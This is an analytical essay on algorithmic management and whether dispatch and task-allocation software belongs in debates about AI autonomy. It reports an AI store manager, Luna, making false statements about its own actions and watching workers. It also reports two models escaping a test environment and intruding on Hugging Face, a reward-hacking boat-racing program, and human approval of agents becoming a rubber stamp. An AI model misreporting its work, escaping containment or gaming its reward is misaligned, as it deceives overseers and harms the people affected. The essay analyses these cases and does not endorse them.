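Fortune (2026) describes the software behind Andon Labs' operations as a group of agents. A lead agent makes the main decisions, and others handle buying, customers and logistics. When a café in the same programme needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers.

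The results were mixed. KTVU reported problems with employees' schedules and large, unnecessary orders. According to the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, Luna made false statements about what it had done, watched employees and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. The entry's summary is AI-generated, and the OECD doesn't present it as its own view, so these details are less certain than the hiring of the store's employees.

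A dispatcher can't make most of these mistakes. It might send the wrong driver to a stadium, but it can't order candles or advertise a job in another country. Engineers can list everything a dispatcher can do to a worker and limit each action. With Luna, they would have to consider everything that someone with a phone, a computer and a budget could do.

Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs says that the business has no human "decision-makers". That may be true of the shop's daily running, but the company kept some important matters out of the agent's control. Fortune reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. An ordinary employer might not be so careful. Chan and colleagues insist that calling a system agentic does not shift responsibility from people to the system, and the employment contracts at Andon Market put that principle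 into practice.

One shop with two employees can't show how well language models manage people. There was no similar shop with a human manager to compare it with, and Andon Labs stands to benefit from the attention. The shop mainly shows that a company can already connect a language model to recruitment, scheduling and supervision at once.

### An experiment in assigning work

A larger experiment, reported in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026), tested how language models weigh a worker's experience against results. In it, 800 people and 21 language models played a manager who assigns projects to a human or an AI worker. The manager saw how accurate each worker was likely to be, and how much the human would enjoy the project compared with the alternative. The first 200 people were not told how important the projects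 were, while the other 600 saw each project labelled low, medium or high stakes.

Collins and colleagues described the choices with this formula:

P(human) = σ( β₀ + β₁ · (accuracy of human − accuracy of AI) + β₂ · enjoyment )

P(human) is the probability that the manager picks the human, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. β₁ and β₂ are the weights on accuracy and enjoyment, and β₀ measures any general preference for one type of worker. Dividing β₁ by β₂ gives the number of points of enjoyment that make up for one point of accuracy.

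People valued one point of accuracy about as much as 3.5 points of enjoyment, so if the human was 10 points less accurate than the AI, it took about 35 points of enjoyment to make up for it. They also cared more about sparing someone an unpleasant task than about giving someone a pleasant one.

The models differed widely, even within the same company. Thirteen of the 21 had exchange rates significantly different from people's. Eight of those thirteen gave enjoyment less weight than people did, with rates from about 4 to 25. Eighteen of the 21 treated pleasant and unpleasant work differently, but for six of those the difference was in the opposite direction from people's.

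The stakes affected the models much more than they affected people. People's exchange rate, the points of enjoyment needed to offset one point of accuracy, rose from about 3 at low stakes to 6 at high stakes. The rate also rose for all 21 models, typically by 18. At high stakes, 11 models had rates above 20. Since accuracy varied in steps of 5 and enjoyment went no higher than 100, no amount of enjoyment could outweigh even the smallest difference in accuracy for those models. For people at high stakes, about 31 points of enjoyment would have been enough.

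When the stakes were low, most of the models gave more weight to workers' enjoyment than people did. But changing a single word in the instructions could greatly change how the models treated workers. If a warehouse used such a model to assign tasks and its software labelled every order in December as high stakes, the model might disregard pickers' preferences for the whole month, even though no one had decided that it should.

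Dispatching software also makes trade-offs, but its engineers can look them up in the code. If the matching formula gives a priority customer's wait four times the usual weight, a works council could ask to change that number. Researchers have to infer a language model's trade-offs from its choices, as Collins and colleagues did. A company that replaces one model with another may also change how its workers are treated, and it wouldn't know without running a similar test.

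The projects were hypothetical, and the 800 people were recruited online and did not need management experience. Real managers do not receive a score for how much an employee will enjoy the work. The managers in the experiment also chose between a human and an AI, whereas a dispatcher chooses between two people. The finding that models differ and respond strongly to the stakes seems more likely to apply to real workplaces than any particular exchange rate.

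### Workers' reactions, and agents that workers supervise

Some managers have begun to make language-model copies of themselves, trained on their messages and past decisions. For *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), Hu and colleagues held six workshops in which 23 managers and workers wrote fictional scenarios about such copies. In the scenarios, the copies did tasks such as attending meetings in a manager's place and passing on information. According to Lee, Lee and Mutlu's summary, workers would accept copies that supplemented a manager's communication but not copies that replaced it. Workshops of this kind show what people expect and fear, but not how workers would behave if a copy started setting their shifts.

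Alibaba has tested the opposite arrangement, with workers supervising the agent. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment from August 2024 with 647 of the company's customer-service workers. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of them to supervise an AI agent on the chats it could handle and to handle the rest themselves. The other 345 worked without the agent. The day after the experiment ended, Alibaba gave the agent to everyone.

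The workers seem to have a great deal of control in this arrangement, but the way Alibaba paid them may have discouraged them from using it. For chats that the agent could handle, Alibaba paid them by the number of chats, whether the agent or a person did the work. For the rest, their pay also depended on quality. A worker paid by volume has a reason to let the agent's answer through and move on, much like a reviewer with 63 seconds for each suspended driver. The customer is the one asking for help, so the agent's grade on Feng and colleagues' levels would again depend on someone other than the person watching it.

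### Adding a language model to a dispatcher

Companies can connect dispatch software to a language-model agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that a system's profile changes when its developers alter what it can do. For example, tools, better reasoning and memory can each turn the same underlying model into a different kind of agent. Their examples are additions to a language model, so applying this reasoning to dispatch software extends it to a new case. The effect on the combined system's profile would depend on where the company put the model.

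The smallest change would be to have a language model explain offers to drivers or answer their complaints, while the matching software still chose the trips. The matching software would gain no agency, but drivers might lose a person to talk to. The explanations could also be wrong. The matching software picks a driver by comparing totals for the whole batch, and a language model without access to those totals could still produce a convincing reason. Luna reportedly made false statements even about its own actions, and this model would be describing another system's calculation.

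A language model could also supply information for the match, for example by scoring a driver's politeness from passengers' written comments. The matching software would add this score to its formula but would still only offer trips, so its agency would hardly change. But a driver who wanted to contest her offers would need to know how the model had interpreted the comments, including any sarcastic ones, as well as the figures in the formula.

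The largest change would come from putting an agent in charge of the dispatcher's settings. An operations manager could tell it to shorten waits at a stadium on Saturday night, and it could lengthen the batch window, offer drivers a bonus, message nearby drivers or raise the penalty for declining trips. The combined system would have much more agency than the dispatcher alone, because it could choose methods that nobody had listed beforehand and apply them to a whole city of drivers. The agent would probably have to adjust the matching software rather than replace it, since a language model would struggle to reason about every batch within a few seconds.

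The agent might be easier for a person to check than the dispatcher. Suppose the dispatcher makes 40,000 matches on Saturday and the agent proposes 12 changes to the dispatcher's settings. Nobody could approve every match, since even five seconds each would take more than 55 hours. A manager could review the 12 changes in an hour, at five minutes each. The company could therefore require approval for everything the agent does, and the agent would then have less autonomy than the dispatcher despite having more agency.

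The manager would have more to think about in each case, though. One approval could affect thousands of drivers. The agent might describe a higher penalty for declining trips as a way to shorten waits, and she would have to work out for herself that it means less work for drivers who avoid the stadium because the passengers are drunk.

Feng and colleagues suggest that independent bodies could certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment. Liu and colleagues advise companies to reassess a system whenever its capabilities or tools change, and they give a group of connected agents the risk tier of its riskiest member. A platform that followed either approach would have to examine the dispatcher and the agent together, even if it had run the dispatcher for years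 without trouble.

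## Whether these systems already belong in debates about AI autonomy

If a platform puts a language-model agent in charge of its dispatcher, the combined system clearly belongs in debates about AI autonomy. It is less clear whether the dispatcher already belonged there on its own. Labour lawyers and AI researchers have defended views that imply different answers, but few address the question directly, so the numbered arguments below are reconstructed from those views.

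### The case for including them

1. AI autonomy is worth debating because software can make consequential decisions about people without meaningful human involvement.
2. What a decision does to someone doesn't depend on how sophisticated the software is.
3. Platforms already let software make such decisions about workers.
4. Debates about AI autonomy should therefore include platforms' software.

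Labour lawyers come closest to arguing that these systems already belong in debates about AI autonomy. In *What if your boss was an algorithm?*, Prassl (later Adams-Prassl) wrote that AI-driven decision-making was quickly becoming an important part of most employer functions, from hiring to daily monitoring. Collins and Atkinson (2023), in *Worker voice and algorithmic management in post-Brexit Britain*, similarly describe employers partly or entirely automating management rather than production. Lawmakers seem to think human involvement matters. According to Adams-Prassl, an attempt to ban the full automation of certain decisions is central to nearly all regulation in this area.

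A critic could object that the premise about human involvement covers too many systems. A bank's computer may freeze a card after a suspicious payment, yet few people would call that AI autonomy. A defender can reply that researchers have studied such cases for years as automated decision-making. Chan and colleagues call their own work on agency a continuation of that research, and say that many of the harms it found also apply to more agentic systems. The reply is fair, but it makes the conclusion less striking, because it places the dispatcher in a debate that has long included credit scores.

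The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor support the premise about sophistication in *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay arguing that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. They consider power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, more important than intelligence. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them based on those predictions. They found that most relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they extend their views to similar technologies that nobody calls AI.

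A learned system is harder to predict than a simple rating cut-off, so it can go wrong in different ways. This is a good reason to use different safeguards for the two, but a driver suspended by either one loses the same income.

The premise about what platforms already do is the easiest to check and the least secure. Uber is contesting the Dutch finding that software alone removed some drivers, and managers deliver most warehouse dismissals. Work allocation is probably the best current example, since no employee approves each match. A defender of the premise then has to argue that thousands of small decisions add up to a consequential one. Chan and colleagues argue this about algorithms in general, warning that trivial actions can be destructive in aggregate. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have significantly raised housing costs across the United States.

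### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason to take ordinary automation seriously. It argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system seizes power.

In their account, economies and governments serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because they need people's labour and thinking to function. If AI replaces that labour and thinking, institutions have less reason to serve people, who also lose some of their power to steer them. The effects can spread, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing governments, which may then make it easier to replace more workers. Eventually people might struggle to secure even basic necessities.

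Software that manages workers is a small part of the debate about AI autonomy. Kulveit and colleagues mention logistics algorithms among the systems to which people have already delegated a small share of economic choices. They also expect companies that maintain strict human oversight to fall behind their competitors. For example, if checking every flagged driver properly takes 29 reviewers, a platform that does so pays 24 more salaries than a rival that employs only five.

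In other respects, the argument doesn't fit dispatch well. Dispatch software has taken over much of the thinking that supervisors did, but platforms still need drivers, and drivers can still strike. Kulveit and colleagues also write that AI systems operate in a regulatory vacuum while employers of people face many rules, but when they wrote this, Article 22 of the GDPR had applied to automated decisions in the EU for more than six years.

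*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The history of dispatch can't show whether this progress will continue, but it shows that companies sometimes reverse course. Uber says it stopped deactivating drivers over ratings in 2022, while it was fighting drivers' lawsuits in Amsterdam. If that is true, handing a decision to software isn't always permanent, at least while workers can go to court.

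Kulveit and colleagues' argument supports studying platforms as an early example of how companies hand decisions over to algorithms, but it doesn't show that a dispatch algorithm is itself an existential danger.

### The case for leaving them out

1. Debates about AI autonomy concern systems that pursue open-ended goals, make their own plans and can act outside the scope that their operators authorised.
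2. A dispatcher or task allocator can't do these things.
3. Including such software would distract people from the dangers that only planning systems pose.
4. Debates about AI autonomy should therefore leave it out.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides definitions that fit this view. It defines AI agents as software that can create "context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", which roughly means working out what to do when the outcome of each step is uncertain.

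Mitchell and colleagues propose five levels of agent, according to how much of the program a model controls. At the first level, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that developers wrote. At the third, it picks a tool and decides how to use it, and at the fourth, it decides which step to take next and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues call only this level fully autonomous, and they oppose building such agents because software with complete freedom to write and run code could override human control.

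A dispatcher is well below that level. It chooses a driver and a rider, but engineers wrote the function that sends the offer.

In July 2026, Hugging Face, the AI company where Mitchell and colleagues worked when they wrote their paper, reported an intrusion involving more than 17,000 actions. Five days later, according to TechCentral.ie's *Agentic AI*, OpenAI said that two of its models had escaped a test environment and were responsible. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) plays down the incident, but people who would exclude dispatch systems from the debate fear this sort of unauthorised action, and no dispatch system could have carried it out.

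The premise about the debate's scope is open to challenge, because Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that risks to people increase as a user cedes control to a system. A platform that lets software suspend drivers has also ceded control, although the drivers bear the risk.

A defender could reply that the danger of ceding control depends on what the system can do with it. Mitchell and colleagues explain that developers control which code an agent can use at the four lower levels, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. They lose that protection once an agent writes its own code. This is a good reason to treat fully autonomous agents separately when the danger is a security breach. It is less relevant when the danger is lost income, because a platform's software can cut workers' earnings using only the functions its engineers gave it.

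Learned software can behave in ways that nobody intended, which might also raise doubts about whether dispatchers stay within their authorised scope. Chan and colleagues describe a program that scored highly in a boat-racing video game by driving in circles instead of finishing the race. Suppose a platform rewards its dispatcher for keeping cancellations low. If hospital patients often cancel because their appointments overrun, the software might learn to send drivers elsewhere, and patients would wait longer. The premise still holds, because the dispatcher would do nothing except offer trips, but staying within its scope would not prevent the harm.

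Whether dispatchers would be a distraction in debates about AI autonomy depends partly on how fast AI advances. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years, AI will enter a loop of self-improvement that produces far more capable models. If so, wrongly suspended drivers may be a comparatively small problem. Of the risks they discuss, Narayanan and Kapoor consider the most speculative to be catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts disastrously against its developer's or user's intent. They think that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, systemic problems such as worsening labour conditions will be far more important.

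Even people who accept the faster forecast have a reason to study workplaces. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that requiring a person to approve every action an AI system takes will usually either turn approval into a rubber stamp or let a less safe competitor win. Companies planning to have employees approve agents' actions could learn from warehouse supervisors and platform reviewers, who already face a similar problem.

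Platform work also gives reason to doubt Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance that a system would have to prove reliable in less critical settings before anyone gave it consequential decisions. A company has less reason to insist on reliability when other people suffer the consequences of mistakes. If software wrongly suspends a driver on a Saturday, she loses a night's earnings, while the platform can usually send someone else. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this problem in other industries, and say that regulation can solve it by making companies bear the consequences of poor safety.

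### The case for two debates

1. Having authority to make decisions is different from having agency, and a system can have a lot of one and little of the other.
2. Authority and agency create different dangers, which need different safeguards.
3. Platform and warehouse software has a lot of delegated authority and little agency.
4. It therefore belongs in a debate about delegated authority, but not in one about agency.

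Chan and colleagues provide much of the basis for this view, because they distinguish autonomy from agency and want researchers to study both older automated decisions and newer agentic systems. In their account, though, the two concepts overlap, because autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact, one of their four characteristics of agency. If a company stops requiring a manager to approve its software's decisions, the software gains authority and also becomes somewhat more agentic by their criteria.

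The two differ despite this overlap. The dispatcher has more authority to act alone than a staffing agent that must ask before spending money, but it has much less agency.

Several of the safeguards Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would also suit both dispatchers and agents. These include giving a system access only to what its task requires and adding a circuit breaker that stops it when it crosses a safety threshold. For example, if a platform normally suspends 30 drivers a day, it could halt automatic suspensions once the number reaches 100 and have someone find out why.

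But a system can pass every test for one danger and still pose the other. A dispatcher that only offers trips may still leave some drivers without enough work, and an agent whose decisions workers can easily appeal may still break into another company's computers.

Labour lawyers have written more about authority. In *Negotiating the Algorithm*, De Stefano (2018) argues for a "human-in-command" approach, in which workers' representatives help govern the technology that manages them. This suits an automated dispatcher better than human approval does, because representatives can negotiate over the reward, or over the penalty for declining trips, without checking every match. It would do much less to contain an agent that escapes a test environment.

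The claim that platform software has little agency could become outdated as companies connect it to language models. People who want two separate debates can divide them by question rather than by product. One question is what software may decide without a person, and the other is what it might do that nobody planned. Dispatch software mainly raises the first, while Luna, the agent that ran the San Francisco shop, raises both.

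Agents may get most of the attention and funding, and researchers who study them may ignore what happens to workers. But researchers can treat these as separate questions and still study them in the same field. Lee, Lee and Mutlu, for example, cite both Mitchell and colleagues' paper and the OECD's employer survey in their study of workplace AI.

The case for two separate debates is the most convincing of the three. It gives due weight to the decisions already being made about workers without implying that a dispatch system could do what OpenAI's models did.

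### Four thought experiments

The table gives the answer each definition implies. The last column uses a cruder definition that none of these writers defends, but that people can easily adopt without noticing now that "AI" so often means a language model.

| Case | Included if software decides without meaningful human involvement | Included if a system plans and acts toward open-ended goals | Included if a system uses a language model |
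|---|---|---|---|
| A one-line rule dismisses anyone below a threshold | Yes | No | No |
| A language model only suggests whom to dismiss | Depends on the manager | Probably not: it may plan but can't act | Yes |
| A language model replaces a dispatcher, with identical outputs | Yes, as before | No, if it can still only offer trips | Yes, though the old dispatcher was not |
| A human manager always obeys the screen | Yes | No, unless the software behind the screen plans | Depends on the software |

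People who want two debates would put a case in the debate about authority if it meets the first definition, and in the debate about agency if it meets the second.

Whether the one-line rule counts as an agent depends on the definition. *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (Konjen, 2025) uses "agent" for software that performs managers' decision-making functions, including software with simple rules. Under Mitchell and colleagues' definition, the rule isn't an agent because it doesn't plan.

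When software applies a dismissal rule automatically, workers lose the protection of a manager's judgement. Suppose 12 people on the same shift fall below the rule's threshold. A manager applying the rule by hand might discover that a conveyor had broken down and make an exception, but the software dismisses all 12. A critic might say the software has no delegated authority, because the employer made the decision when it wrote the rule. The employer has arguably abolished the manager's judgement rather than delegated it, but the workers lose the same protection in both cases.

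*The AI Agent Index* says that chatbots often cause harm through people who act on their output, while agents can cause it directly. By that distinction, a language model that only makes suggestions isn't an agent. Yet it could propose a detailed plan to dismiss 20 people over six months, and an uncritical manager could carry out every step.

If autonomy depends on human involvement, a regulator can't classify the software just by inspecting its code. The same model might count as autonomous at a warehouse where the manager accepts every suggestion, but not at one where the manager investigates them.

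*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) treats generative AI that manages people as a specialised form of algorithmic management, not a separate phenomenon. That seems right when a language model replaces a dispatcher and makes drivers the same offers. The model affects drivers exactly as the old dispatcher did, so it would be strange to start worrying about their treatment only now.

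It is hard to know that a language model's outputs are identical to the old dispatcher's. Suppose the model departs from the dispatcher's choice once in 10,000 matches on average. A test of 10,000 matches would have a 37 per cent chance of finding no difference. Yet on a Saturday with 40,000 matches, the platform should expect about four different choices. If the model can still only offer trips, these would be four unusual matches. If the platform has also given it access to email and a budget, past matches are a poor guide to what it might do.

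European regulators' guidelines would treat a manager's decisions as solely automated if he only followed instructions on a screen. If he followed a handbook from head office instead, he would have just as little influence, but nobody would call the handbook autonomous. A lack of meaningful human involvement is therefore not enough for AI autonomy, because software must also have produced the decision.

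Workers might still care whether their manager is a person. *AI and jobs* describes five studies in which participants reported lower status and more negative emotions under algorithmic management, including when the manager was based on the language model GPT-3. In another experiment, on an online marketplace for small tasks, participants' performance, motivation and sense of fairness did not differ significantly between AI and human management. If the five studies better reflect real workplaces, having a person deliver the software's decisions could make workers feel better about those decisions, even if the decisions stayed the same.

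### What inclusion would change

Including these systems in debates about AI autonomy would affect how companies and regulators evaluate them, which failures get reported and who is held responsible for harm. The effects would depend on whether the systems are included because of their authority or their agency.

Agency would be a poor basis for evaluating dispatch software. Chan and colleagues suggest that society might set a threshold of agency above which nobody could use a system in sectors such as energy, finance or health care. Dispatch software might stay below the threshold because it can do so little, and their examples don't include employment. An evaluation based on authority would examine how often the software is wrong, who suffers when it is, and whether anyone can correct it.

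Chan and colleagues also recommend simulations before deployment and "reward reports" that document what a system appears to optimise, and both would suit learned dispatch well. A platform could simulate a month of trips before changing its dispatcher's reward and compare what different drivers earn. If pay fell from €20 an hour to €17 for a tenth of drivers and rose to €20.60 for the rest, the average would still rise to €20.24, so a platform that measured only the average would see an improvement.

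Incident reporting would be harder to adapt. The attack on Hugging Face was a distinct event, and the journalist Mathew Ingram reports that researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent a week at OpenAI analysing it. A platform, by contrast, might wrongly suspend 100 drivers in a month because its cut-off is too strict. If an incident means an action outside a system's authority, the platform has nothing to report, because the software did what the company told it to. If an incident means serious harm, regulators have to decide whether the suspensions count as one incident or 100.

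Regulators could instead require a report when an independent check finds that more than a certain share of suspensions were wrong. That wouldn't catch unfair allocation of work. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people can usually trace a transport accident to a product's failure, but struggle to attribute harms to social media. A wrongful suspension is more like the accident, because it has a date and a cause that someone can investigate. A gradual fall in a driver's offers is harder to trace, like the harms of social media, so regulators would need regular data on how platforms distribute work.

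Including these systems in debates about AI autonomy could also make it easier for employers to blame the software. De Stefano discusses how giving robots legal capacity, rights and obligations could harm workers. If dispatch software were a legal person, for example, a platform might tell an underpaid driver to sue the software, which has no money.

Using an autonomous system does not have to relieve an employer of responsibility. Chan and colleagues compare the people behind an agentic system with employers who are liable for negligent hiring. In the case against Uber, the Dutch regulator treated the lack of human involvement as the violation. An employer in Europe that describes its dismissal software as fully autonomous may therefore be admitting that it broke the law.

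Agents make responsibility harder to assign because their operators may not foresee what the agents will do. A company that sets a rating cut-off of 4.6 knows that drivers rated 4.5 will lose their accounts, but one that tells an agent to cut labour costs may be surprised by the agent's methods. It might then blame the developer, which could reply that the company gave the agent too much access. Negligent hiring is a useful comparison, because an employer can be at fault for putting an unsuitable person in charge of staff even if it couldn't have predicted exactly what that person would do.
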